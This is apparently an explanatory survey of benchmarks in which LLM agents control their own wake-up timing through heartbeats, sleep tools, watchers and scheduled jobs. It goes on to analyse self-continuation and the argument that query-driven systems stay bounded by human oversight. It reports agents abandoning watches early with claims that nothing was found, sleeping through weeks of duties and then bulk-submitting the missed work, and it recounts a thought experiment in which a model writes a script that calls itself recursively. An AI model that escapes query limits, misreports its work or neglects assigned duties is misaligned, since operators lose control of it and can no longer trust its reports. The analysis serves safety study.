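A model that chooses when to run could avoid the wasted calls of a fixed timer and be ready when something happens, but it could also wake too late. In 2026, several groups measured how well this works using benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Some varied when the model received a reminder, and others varied when the harness called the model. The results were mixed.

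### Optional and fixed heartbeats in a simulated week

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to do something at the right time in the future, such as taking a pill at breakfast. One test of it is Virtual Week, a board game in which players move through simulated days and have to remember errands. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts the game for language models.

One version of the experiment covers one week in 80 steps. At each step, the harness shows the model a short scene, three ways to continue it and a menu that mixes real errands with decoys. The model has to continue the scene and can also pick any errands that are due. The scene doesn't always show which errands are due, so the model sometimes has to query one of 11 information channels, which it sees only on request. For instance, it has to query the clock to send an e-mail at 11:50, and a clinic's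 website to fill in a form once the clinic posts it.

The score, called Set-F1, penalizes both missed errands and unnecessary ones:

*Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)*

*TP* (true positives) is the number of due errands the model picked, *FP* (false positives) is the number of picks that were not due at that step, and *FN* (false negatives) is the number of due errands it left out. Suppose three errands are due: sending a budget note, answering a moved calendar call and checking in with a manager. A model that picks the first two has two true positives and one false negative, so it scores 4/5, or 80 percent. A model that picks the budget note and a decoy has one true positive, one false positive and two false negatives, so it scores 2/5, or 40 percent. The benchmark adds up the counts for the whole week before applying the formula.

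Liu and Gabriel ran eight models once in each of several setups. In one, the model kept a to-do list of at most five items and rewrote it at every step. In the heartbeat setups, at regular intervals of simulated time, the harness added a message that suggested channels to check. With the optional heartbeat, the model could switch these messages on or off and choose an interval of 30 or 60 minutes. With the fixed heartbeats, the harness switched them on every morning.

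The heartbeats in this experiment change only the prompt. The harness calls the model at every step in every setup, whereas OpenClaw's heartbeat starts a turn that would not otherwise happen. The experiment therefore shows whether models benefit from choosing their own reminders, but not whether they can choose when to run.

| Setup | Mean Set-F1, eight models | Mean without Qwen3-8B | False positives, all models | Queries, all models |
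|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0 | 62.6 | 199 | 106 |
| To-do list | 62.8 | 65.0 | 134 | 118 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1 | 64.1 | 178 | 130 |
| Fixed heartbeat, 60 minutes | 56.6 | 58.6 | 422 | 172 |
| Fixed heartbeat, 30 minutes | 57.8 | 60.4 | 489 | 203 |

The GPT-5.4 agent scored 79.1 with the optional heartbeat. The paper's abstract gives its score as 65.1, but that figure is the mean over all eight models.

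The optional heartbeat ranks first only because of Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the open models, which scored 71.9 with it and between 39.8 and 47.8 in the other four setups. Without that model, the to-do list leads by about a point. Each model was run only once in each setup, so there is no way to tell whether the optional heartbeat suits Qwen3-8B unusually well or whether the high score was due to chance.

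The optional heartbeat's lead over the fixed heartbeats is more consistent. Seven of the eight models scored higher with it than with the 60-minute heartbeat, and six scored higher than with the 30-minute one. The clearest exception was Qwen3-32B, which scored 57.5 with the 30-minute heartbeat and 48.5 with the optional one.

The fixed reminders helped with the clock-dependent errands they were meant for. With one every 30 minutes, the models completed 60.4 percent of these errands, compared with 54.7 percent with the optional heartbeat and 46.4 percent with no aid. But they also made about three false picks every four steps, up from about one every three steps. The reminder only suggests a check, but a model may read it as a hint that something is due. The standing instructions, which allow the model to act when it is unsure, may add to the problem.

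Checking much more often did not solve this either. In another setup, three helper agents suggested queries to a coordinating agent. The models made 1,661 queries in total, and their mean score fell to 45.2.

Five other models have since beaten the 65.1 mean on this benchmark, scoring between 70.1 and 76.2. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, gave each model a list of pending intentions, with the goal, any condition for acting and the messages behind each one. At each step the model decided whether to act on an intention, look up a missing fact or wait, and the software removed a one-off intention once the model had acted on it. Two of the five, both Claude models, had extra help because the system received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day. The harness still called the model at every step, so the improvement came from better decisions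 about what was due, not from changes in when the model was called.

### Three timing tools over weeks of replayed news

Jin and colleagues varied the timing of the calls. Their agents could use a sleep tool, write watcher programs or manage a timetable of scheduled jobs, and followed recorded news and markets for two weeks to two months of simulated time. The experiments covered eight tasks and eight models. Each combination of model and tool ran three to six times, and a run ended early if it used up its budget. Most of the models were inexpensive, because weeks of wake-ups become expensive. Jin and colleagues left out stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol where cheaper models from the same family already used up $20 in a run.

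In the *breakout news* task, the agent watches eight markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on questions such as whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates. It has to send an alert in the 24 hours before a price moves abruptly and correctly predict the direction. An alert sent after the move has begun does not count. The three four-week periods contained 88 such moves. The score is again F1, which here combines the share of moves the agent caught with the share of its alerts that were right.

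| Model | Sleep | Watcher | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.2 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 13.2 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.4 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

All of these scores are low. A score of 15 could mean that the agent caught a fifth of the moves and that seven out of eight alerts were wrong. Scheduled jobs did better than the sleep tool for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, though for two models the difference was only 0.3 points. Watcher programs helped both GPT models and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and hurt the other five.

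The better designs also tended to cost more on this task. GPT-5.6 Luna cost an average of $4.84 per run with the sleep tool, $7.16 with watchers and $10.81 with scheduled jobs. DeepSeek-V4-flash cost $16.59 with scheduled jobs and $7.32 with the sleep tool, for nearly the same score. But across all tasks, models and tools, cost and score were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09.

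In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra benefited from setting its own timing. At midnight on March 6, it decided to sleep until 13:40 because a US employment report was due that day. It woke up, read the news and sent an alert that a price would fall, which happened one minute later. In one of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs with scheduled jobs, a routine call came at 12:05 that day, and the model predicted a move in the wrong direction. Planning around an expected event was rare, however. Jin and colleagues found it in one of Terra's runs with the sleep tool, in three runs with watchers and in none with scheduled jobs, although the agents could have added a job for the right time.

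In another task, the agent kept up probability forecasts for 60 questions over a month, without seeing market prices. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always gave the average frequency of "yes" would score zero. Scheduled jobs did worst here: Terra scored 34.2 with watchers, 16.6 with the sleep tool and −5.4 with scheduled jobs. Agents woke most often with scheduled jobs, which gave them more chances to revise forecasts they should have left alone. At each call they tended to push their forecasts further towards yes or no, until many were confident and wrong.

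### Oversleeping, and a schedule the agent cannot edit

The choice of tool mattered most in two browser tasks. In the first, agents had to enter 63 company filings into a fund's web app, each before the stock exchange next opened. In the second, they managed a trading account for two weeks. They had to place a protective order within two hours of each of 29 trades and respond to each of two demands for more funds within four hours. The table shows the percentage of these duties that each of five models completed on time.

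| Model | Filings: sleep | Filings: watcher | Filings: scheduled | Account: sleep | Account: watcher | Account: scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3 | 70.9 | 83.1 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.0 | 76.2 | 61.4 | 76.2 | 49.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 64.0 | 74.1 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 25.9 | 70.4 | 82.5 | 39.6 | 77.4 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 28.6 | 32.0 | 73.8 |

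Agents with the sleep tool sometimes skipped entire days. GPT-5.6 Luna spent only $0.14 on two months of filings with this tool, compared with $1.10 with scheduled jobs, so it probably did very little. Jin and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for scheduled jobs over sleeping in both tasks, but this is hard to reconcile with their mean scores for the trading account. Four of the eight models did better on that task with the sleep tool, including Qwen3.7-plus, which had the highest score of all.

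The three-week sleep mentioned earlier happened during a simpler task, writing a daily digest of popular Reddit posts. Claude Haiku 4.5 delivered its digests normally for a week before that sleep, then tried to submit the rest on the last day.

This could not have happened with scheduled jobs, regardless of the model's judgement, because the agent can add calls to the timetable but cannot edit or remove those the researchers put there at the start, such as the daily call for the digest. The sleep tool has no fixed calls, so a model that picks a bad delay receives no calls until the delay runs out.

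The comparison between sleeping and scheduled jobs therefore changes both how the agent specifies times and whether it is guaranteed a minimum number of calls. In one of GPT-5.6 Luna's breakout-news runs, the agent never added a job. The harness called it every six hours, as an ordinary clock heartbeat would, so its score doesn't measure how well it could plan its own calls. A fairer test would cap the sleep tool's delay, as Claude Code does with its one-hour limit, or let the agent delete the guaranteed calls.

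A side experiment came close to the first of these. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the harness of a GPT-5.6 Luna agent every three simulated days, and one of its changes limited how long the agent could sleep between news checks. The breakout score rose from 11.2 to 13.3, but the limit may have contributed little, because the runs varied widely and Sol made other changes too.

An agent may also do no work even when its calls are guaranteed. One agent with scheduled jobs decided to wait for more comments and missed its notifications. Another did nothing each time it was called.

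A less obvious problem was that agents chose a wake-up interval at the start and kept it. In a task that rewarded spotting popular Reddit posts early, the median delay of agents with the sleep tool changed by less than an hour from week to week. A Qwen3.7-plus run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours. Credit for a post falls steadily to zero over the first six hours. If posts arrive evenly and the agent recommends them at its next wake-up, a six-hour interval earns half the possible credit on average, and a 12-hour interval earns a quarter. The longer interval alone would only halve the score, so the 12-hour run probably also chose its posts badly.

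To reduce the effect of a bad start, Jin and colleagues started three agents at once and each day used only the output of the one that had done best so far. On the Reddit task, this raised the score in all six combinations of model and tool, at 1.61 times the cost on average. It did not consistently help with breakout news, where a bad start was less of a problem.

They also estimated how much of the variation in scores among the five strongest models on each task came from the model, the tool, the combination of the two and chance differences between repeated runs. Chance differences were the largest source of variation on every task. The tool alone accounted for 31 percent of the variation in each web task, 11 percent in breakout news and 7 percent in forecasting. On the task of spotting popular posts, the combination of model and tool accounted for 38 percent, so the best tool depended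 heavily on the model.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the agents themselves, since one early choice can affect everything that follows. In a task that required hourly price reports, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 27.5 points with the sleep tool and 4.7 with scheduled jobs. An operator who runs an agent only once might therefore care as much about this spread as about the average.

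### Naming a condition instead of a delay

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared sleeping with waiting for a named condition, as a watcher does. It used 100 tasks on imitation websites, such as watching a share price until it reaches $500 or applying for a new job that mentions a certain skill. Each simulation lasted ten minutes. In 20 of the tasks the event never happened, and the agent succeeded only if it was still watching at the end.

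One version of the agent had a `sleep` tool, and the other had a tool called `wait_for`, which takes a condition in plain words and a time limit. It works roughly like this:

```
before = text of the web page
once a second, until the time limit:
    changes = new text on the page that has not been checked yet
    if there are changes:
        ask the model whether they meet the condition
        if yes: return to the agent
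```

The harness thus makes a short inference call when something on the page changes and none while the page stays the same.

| Model and longest wait | Tool | Tasks completed (of 100) | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 10 minutes | `wait_for` | 75 | $0.23 | 51.7 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, 10 minutes | `sleep` | 68 | $1.17 | 42.3 seconds |
| GPT-4o, 10 minutes | `wait_for` | 48 | $0.13 | 22.8 seconds |
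| GPT-4o, 10 minutes | `sleep` | 46 | $0.29 | 48.6 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, 10 minutes | `wait_for` | 48 | $0.01 | 60.1 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, 10 minutes | `sleep` | 49 | $0.02 | 123.8 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, 40 minutes | `wait_for` | 69 | $0.48 | 54.8 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, 40 minutes | `sleep` | 56 | $4.65 | 38.9 seconds |

The clearest difference between `sleep` and `wait_for` is in cost. Agents using `sleep` slept too briefly, often for five or ten seconds, or not at all, so they ran up costs by checking the page repeatedly. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 cost almost ten times as much with `sleep` as with `wait_for`. It reacted faster with `sleep`, by 16 seconds at the median, but the reaction times cover only successful tasks, so they leave out events that an agent missed.

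With `sleep`, GPT-5.4 also sometimes gave up early, ending the task with a message that it had checked and found nothing, although its instructions were to keep watching. Of the 20 tasks in which no event occurred, it completed 14 with `sleep` and 19 with `wait_for`. In the 40-minute version, most of its failures with `sleep` came from stopping early. In the ordinary loop, a model can stop at every call, and an agent that checks every few seconds makes many calls before anything happens.

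The ranking reverses for tasks that require the agent to act during the watch, such as opening each conversation to look for an attachment. GPT-5.4 completed 60 percent of these with `sleep` and 50 percent with `wait_for`, and the two weaker models also did better with `sleep`. This is probably because `wait_for` checks only the open page, so it can't detect information that appears only after a click.

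The events came at random times, so an agent could not have learned when to expect them. Most conditions were also clear-cut and stayed true once met. A share price that dips below a limit for a few seconds would be a harder test of both tools.

A watcher can do the whole job when the job is as simple as the condition that triggers it. In Jin and colleagues' hourly price task, the model could write a program that fetched the prices and sent the report without calling the model again. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100 percent with a watcher, at a cost of $0.23. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 99.8 percent with a watcher, 57.0 with the sleep tool and 37.1 with scheduled jobs. DeepSeek-V4-flash cost only $0.05 but averaged 54.7 percent, and its scores varied hugely between runs, probably because a mistake in the program spoils every report until someone fixes it.

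### When the model takes too long to think

In the experiments by Liu and Gabriel and by Jin and colleagues, the simulated clock stops while the model generates its output. In real use, time passes during generation, so a model that wakes up on time can still act too late. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates. In one task, the agent has to ask some colleagues who will order a cab, then order it itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

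The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is informative. GPT-5 completed fewer of the time-sensitive tasks with more reasoning, falling from 5.2 percent with minimal reasoning to 2.3 percent with low and none with high. On tasks that required long sequences of actions without such deadlines, it improved from 31.9 to 52.7 to 69.2 percent across the same settings. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best result on the timed tasks, at 8.5 percent.

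Froger and colleagues then repeated the timed tasks as if inference took no time. The score of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0 to 34.4 percent, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet without extended reasoning rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. Slow inference therefore explains a large part of the failures, but GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks. A few tasks also required several actions within a short time, which a harness that runs one tool call per inference call cannot always manage.

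### Leaving the timing to a smaller model

In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to decide when an agent should act using less compute than a large model needs. They studied desktop assistants that follow a person's activity and sometimes offer help unasked. One such assistant checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, and each check requires an inference call even if the assistant stays silent.

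A small neural network replaced this check. It receives a graph that links each event, such as an edit or a web search, to the files, applications and pages involved. It uses the graph to compute the probability that help is welcome and to pick out the relevant files or pages. The harness calls the language model only when the probability reaches 0.5.

Liu and colleagues compared triggers by measuring how often each one gave a higher score to an event where help was needed than to one where it wasn't. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The small network was right 73.8 percent of the time and took 11 milliseconds per event. The best of three language-model triggers was right 66.8 percent of the time and took 40 milliseconds.

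Adding the network as a trigger raised the F1 scores of 14 language models for useful suggestions by an average of 16.7 points. Most of that gain did not come from better timing. When the models received the same list of relevant files and the same instructions but ran on every event, they scored only 3.2 points lower than with the trigger. Replacing the list with random entries lowered scores by 8.6 points.

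The language-model triggers in the comparison were also small, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. The result answers the title's question for routine monitoring of this kind, where a much smaller network is good enough and far cheaper to run. It doesn't show that a leading model, cost aside, would judge the timing worse than the smaller network.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, applied the same idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. Such agents usually pause for a fixed time after each action, ranging from zero to ten seconds in the official scripts for OSWorld, a common benchmark. Su and colleagues had a small, 0.8-billion-parameter model watch the screen and answer fixed questions, such as whether a page was still loading. Ordinary code then used the answers to wake the main model, interrupt its reasoning or cancel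 a click whose target had disappeared.

On 100 OSWorld tasks, this method cut the time spent outside reasoning by 33 percent, while the success rate stayed about the same, at 68.0 percent compared with 66.3. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, it raised the success rate from 39.5 to 44.2 percent for the larger of two agent models. The main model needed no new tools or instructions and had no control over its own timing.

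### When a fixed schedule helps

In these experiments, models chose delays poorly. They slept for seconds when the wait was long and for days when work was due. More frequent reminders or calls did not reliably help. The fixed reminders led to more false picks in the simulated week. Frequent calls coincided with overconfident forecasts in the prediction task and with giving up early on the imitation websites.

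Fixed schedules did worse than the model's own choice in Liu and Gabriel's experiment but often did better in Jin and colleagues'. A plausible explanation for this apparent conflict is that the schedules served different purposes. In the simulated week, the harness called the model at every step anyway, so a fixed heartbeat could only add prompts to look for something to do. In the filing task, the fixed schedule called the model at times when it would otherwise have stayed asleep. This would mean that a schedule helps when the main risk is a missed call and hurts when the main risk is unnecessary action. The forecasting task fits this explanation, since an agent there loses little by leaving a sound forecast alone. No experiment has tested the explanation directly, for example by adding unneeded calls to the filing task.

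The best design also changes with the model. Watchers improved GPT-5.6 Luna's breakout alerts but cut MiniMax-M3's score by more than half. With the trading account, Qwen3.7-plus did best with the sleep tool, but DeepSeek-V4-flash did worst with it. Repeated runs differ so much that a developer would have to try each tool several times on the actual task to find out which one suits an agent.

These studies measured usefulness, speed and cost, but not safety, and some of their scoring rules reward persistence. For example, Maldaner and colleagues count an agent as failing if it stops watching for an event that never comes. No test had a person tell an agent to stop scheduling calls, or checked whether it kept waking up after finishing its work. Liu and Gabriel's simulated week comes closest, because it includes two errands that a later message cancels. If a model carries one out anyway, that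 counts as a false positive under Set-F1, the same as an e-mail sent at the wrong hour.

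## How to tell self-continuation from an externally driven loop

One agent in Jin and colleagues' study never added a job to its timetable but still received a call every six hours. Its log would look much like that of an agent that had scheduled the same calls itself. To tell which agent was continuing itself, we need to know what would have happened if the model had written something different.

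### Changing one output

The test proposed here does not come from a published source. Take one output from a run, keep the harness and the outside world the same, and replace the output with another that the model could have written. Then compare the next inference call in the two versions:

1. Does the call still happen?
2. Does it come at the same time?
3. Does it have the same prompt?

In symbols, let *o* be the output, *H* the harness and *W* the outside world. Together they determine the next call:

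*(happens, time, prompt) = F(o, H, W)*

The call depends on the model in one of these respects if some change in *o* changes that part of the result while *H* and *W* stay fixed.

A model's output can affect whether the model is called again, when it is called, or what the next prompt contains, and a system may allow one of these without the others. In Hermes's self-paced loop, a reworded progress report can change when the next call comes, but the call happens either way and repeats the same task. In OpenClaw, a new line in the heartbeat checklist changes the next prompt but not its timing. In MemGPT, including or omitting the heartbeat flag on a successful tool call determines whether the model is called again.

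Keeping the world fixed means not changing how people, clocks and tools would respond to each output, so a different search term still returns different results. When comparing prompts, we leave out the copy of the model's own output that most harnesses add to the history, because otherwise nearly every prompt would count as different. The test also follows one particular call. If a heartbeat request causes a call at 10:01 and a timer causes another at 10:30, removing the request removes the 10:01 call, even though the model still runs at 10:30.

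One useful test is to replace the model's output with a neutral reply, such as "OK", that neither asks to continue nor gives a stop command. If the calls to the model then stop, its requests were keeping the sequence going, which is self-continuation in the strict sense. If the calls continue, something else is driving the loop, and the model can at most stop it.

### Six hard cases

| Case | Does the next call depend on the output? | Does its time? | Does its prompt? | After a neutral reply |
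|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool call | Yes | Only through how long the tool takes | Yes, through the tool's result | The turn ends |
| Automatic heartbeat after an error | Yes, through the error | Only through how long the tool takes to fail | Yes, through the error message | The turn ends |
| AutoGPT in continuous mode | Only through `task_complete` | Only through how long the command takes | Yes, through the command's result | The loop continues |
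| Fixed clock with a checklist the model edits | Only if the model empties the checklist | No | Yes | The clock continues |
| Watcher program the model wrote last week | Not on today's output, unless it changes the watcher | Same | Same | The watcher continues |
| Person who always types "continue" | No | Hardly | No | The person types "continue" |

A positive result is weak evidence of what a model is trying to do, as the error case shows. Suppose a MemGPT agent misspells an argument to a search tool and leaves the heartbeat flag false. The tool fails, so the harness calls the model again. Setting the flag to true would not change this, but correcting the spelling would prevent the second model call. That call therefore depends on the model's output, although the model did not request it.

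In continuous mode, the model can end the loop, but the loop does not need the model's requests to keep running. The clock with the editable checklist is nearly the reverse of a heartbeat request, because the model can write the instruction for a later call but does not cause the call. For example, it can write "check whether the flight is delayed" and receive that line as an instruction half an hour later, when the clock triggers a call.

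For the watcher, the answer depends on which output we change. Suppose the model wrote a program last Monday that calls it when a share price passes a limit, and the price passes that limit today. The call would still happen if we replaced this morning's output with a neutral reply, but not if we replaced last Monday's. By today, the watcher is effectively part of the harness. If the operator switched to a different model on Wednesday, the agent as a whole is still continuing itself, but the current model is responding to a trigger that the previous model set up.

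*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without user involvement, and describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A person who types "continue" without reading the agent's output seems to be an approver, but the agent would get the same calls from a slow timer.

If a person reads the output and types "continue" only when work remains, the next call depends on the model through that person's judgement. A reply that ends "Two files left, shall I go on?" makes another call more likely. The essay *Tools want to become agents* describes an extreme version, in which an advisory system gets people to consult it often and always follow its advice. That system's harness could be an ordinary chat window with no continuation mechanism. A complete test result should therefore include how the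 output leads to the next call, because a person involved in that step can still refuse.

### How published classifications compare

Attempts to distinguish agents from other programs are older than language models. Franklin and Graesser (1996) proposed a formal definition for this in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* Recent classifications mostly divide agents by what the model, the user or a timer controls.

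Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, which introduces the company's smolagents library, grades systems by how much the model's output affects the flow of the program. It presents agency as a spectrum and marks the levels with stars:

| Stars | What the model's output controls | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in the program's flow | Simple processor |
| 1 | Which branch the program takes | Router |
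| 2 | Which function runs, with which arguments | Tool call |
| 2 | Whether the loop continues | Multi-step agent |
| 3 | Whether another agentic workflow starts | Multi-agent |
| 3 | The code that runs, including new tools | Code agent |

The blog post *Agents, agents, better agents…* quotes an older version of the table, which gave multi-step agents three stars. The current version gives them the same rating as tool calls. That makes sense for the ordinary loop, where a tool call both takes an action and keeps the loop going. But Hugging Face's sample code separates the two by checking `llm_should_continue` before each new action.

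These levels cover the first question of the test but leave out timing, so a model that continues at once would get the same number of stars as one that sleeps for a week. MemGPT and AutoGPT's continuous mode would also share a level because the model's output can end both loops, although a neutral reply stops only MemGPT. The model's control over the loop can also be limited by a cap on steps. According to Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, one version of the library stopped an agent after six steps by default.

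Letta divides a single pass through the loop more finely. The agent has to call a tool or send a message, reason, or terminate, and either the model or the surrounding architecture can control each choice. This is close to the test for whether a call happens, but it too doesn't cover when the next call happens.

The team behind Claude Code classifies loops by what the user hands off. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) distinguishes four kinds:

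| Loop | What the user hands off | What starts the work | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | The check | A user's prompt | Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information |
| Goal-based | The stop condition | A user's prompt | The work meets the goal or reaches a cap on turns |
| Time-based | The trigger | A set interval | The user cancels it or the work is complete |
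| Proactive | The prompt | An event or schedule, with no person present | Each task ends at its goal, and the routine runs until someone turns it off |

The division helps a user decide which job to hand off next, but it doesn't specify who takes over that job. In a goal-based loop, the user might ask for a web page that scores at least 90 on a quality test, with a limit of five tries. Whenever Claude tries to stop, a second model checks the score and sends Claude back to work if it is too low. If the page scores 85, Claude is called again even if its last message says "finished" instead of "still working". Claude can prevent the next call by changing the page's code so that it scores 90. The user has handed off the stop condition, but Claude has less control over stopping than it does in a turn-based loop.

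A loop's trigger can come from a clock, as with `/loop 5m`, or from the model, as in a self-paced loop. When the user doesn't write the whole prompt, the rest may come from someone other than the model. In Anthropic's example of a proactive loop, the user writes an hourly instruction to look for bug reports in a chat channel, and the people who report the bugs supply the rest of the prompt.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separates what prompts an agent to look for useful work from when it does that work. A user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review can prompt the search, and the paper calls the last of these "agent-triggered". The work can then wait until the user is away. In one example, an agent notices in the evening that a research paper lacks some experiments and runs them overnight, when the user no longer needs the processors. This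 matches the test's distinction between whether a call happens and when. But an OpenClaw heartbeat that reviews outstanding tasks would probably count as agent-triggered, even though a timer starts it.

### Does a heartbeat make a model active?

*Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, April 2026) proposes a heartbeat, a periodic signal that prompts an AI system to choose among activities such as planning, recalling, criticizing and "dreaming" (internal processing while no outside task is pending). Su claims that this turns the system from "a passive responder into an active agent capable of self-initiated thinking."

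At each tick *k*, with ticks a fixed interval Δ*t* apart, a scheduler selects an activity:

*t(k) = k · Δt*

*a(k) = π(s(k))*

Here *s(k)* is the state of the system and its surroundings, and π is a rule that the scheduler learns from past activity. Only the second equation includes the state, so with a fixed interval, the system's earlier output can affect what it does at the next tick, but not whether or when the tick comes. Su also allows adaptive intervals, and if these depended on the model's output, the timing would pass the test.

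A system with a heartbeat does things that no user asked for at that moment, and it may look active to its owner. But this activity comes from the whole system, including the clock, and the model inside it may be as passive as it would be without the heartbeat.

The experiments did not test the claim, because they did not run a language model agent. Su generated 1,800 artificial days of hourly human activity in six categories, such as resting and carrying out a task, and trained a small neural network to predict each day from the previous three. On 270 test days, its predictions included all six categories. Their variety, measured as entropy, was 2.31 bits, compared with 2.35 in the data. The network therefore got the mix of activities about right, but this measure does not depend on their order.

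Su then added a seventh activity, which could occur in the artificial data only between 12:00 and 14:00 on hot, sunny days. In the paper's example day, the activity occurs at 12:00, but the network predicts it at 16:00. These results concern how well a network can learn a routine, and don't compare an agent that has a heartbeat with one that doesn't.

### The argument from query-driven activation

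Self-continuation matters for safety because of an old idea that a system which acts only when asked is limited by how often people ask. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A query-driven system runs only when it receives a query.
2. It does a limited amount of work on each query and then stops.
3. A person decides whether to send the next query.
4. The total work therefore can't exceed the number of queries people send, multiplied by the limit for each.
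5. With continuation requests, the system's own output can cause the next query.
6. People's decisions to send queries therefore no longer limit the total.

If people send *N* queries and each leads to at most *b* minutes of work, the total is at most *N · b*. With 20 queries of one minute each, that is 20 minutes. If each query can start a chain of up to *L* calls, each taking at most *b* minutes, the limit becomes *N · L · b*, or more than 33 hours for chains of 100 calls. If chains can be any length, the formula gives no upper limit.

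The parts of this argument come from different authors. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI that Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew in a critique of an organization working on AI risk. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his example of a tool, Google Maps, which computes a route and displays it for him to "consider, use and export or discard as I wish." This supports the premise that a person decides what happens next. Karnofsky also wrote that some tools have an "agent mode", as IBM's Watson did when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The same program can therefore be a tool or an agent, depending on how people set it up.

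A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* writes that "the default state of tool AI is to do nothing." The commenter argues that such a system, if told to do a finite task and stop, has no reason to create a helper that carries on, because that would disobey the instruction to stop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes it this way: a "genie" carries out a command and then waits for another, while a "sovereign" acts autonomously, possibly toward long-range objectives. The guide adds that the line between them is fine. For example, a genie told to "look after my website" might never need another command if it had a wake-up tool to schedule its own calls. The guide also notes drawbacks of waiting for people. They have to be present to give instructions and consent, and they may be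 too slow for the system to compete with more autonomous ones. These drawbacks are an incentive to add continuation.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets the limit by the task instead of the query. Drexler argues that AI can take the form of many services, each with a task of limited scope and duration. The forum LessWrong defines his term "AI service" as something that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time." In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler described the AI systems of the time in much the same way.

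Drexler is replying to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that intelligent systems with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. He accepts this for goals that extend indefinitely into the future. But a system that has to translate one sentence would waste effort by acquiring resources for next year, however intelligent it is. Great ability alone therefore does not create open-ended goals.

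When an agent can request its own next call, queries no longer limit how long it runs, but its task may still do so. An agent that needs 50 calls to repair a set of failing tests requests 49 of them itself, and its task can still end when the tests pass. Drexler warns about a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. If a clock started every call, that system would not count as self-continuing, but its task would have no natural end. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for the number of calls, but the danger of those calls depends largely on the system's objective.

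A query-driven system can also continue after it answers, because the answer can lead to more calls. In the thought experiment *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a language model only answers questions and has no memory, long-term plans or wants. When a user asks for a better way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, it replies with a short script. The script calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again to write code for each idea, and runs the code.

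With five ideas, the script makes six calls. If each of the five resulting programs worked the same way, they would make 30 more, and the 25 programs from that round would make 150. This can happen without the model wanting to continue, because a script that calls a capable model is a good answer to the question. In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it, and that decision keeps the system bounded. An AI's advice could put pressure on that decision. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for almost any goal would use the AI itself, so a good planning tool would tend to recommend turning it into an agent.

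### Objections to the argument

Operators build the loop and can remove it, so the model has no influence that a person did not grant. The test allows for this by keeping the harness fixed. Even so, if everyone forgets about a system that can request its own continuation, it may keep running until a stop condition applies or someone notices and ends it, whereas a forgotten query-driven system does nothing.

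The objection is stronger if the operator caps the number of steps beforehand. With a cap of six steps per query, as in the smolagents version above, the total is at most 6 · *N* · *b*. Continuation then raises the limit sixfold, but the limit still depends on how many queries people send. So the argument's claim that people's decisions no longer limit the total holds only for harnesses without an effective cap.

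Another objection is that every agent that uses tools in several steps already continues itself. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation for an agent-building framework, describes a cycle that continues until the model decides it has enough information to respond. By the test, this is self-continuation, because a neutral reply would end the cycle. Self-continuation can be harmless, as it is when an assistant looks up tomorrow's weather before answering.

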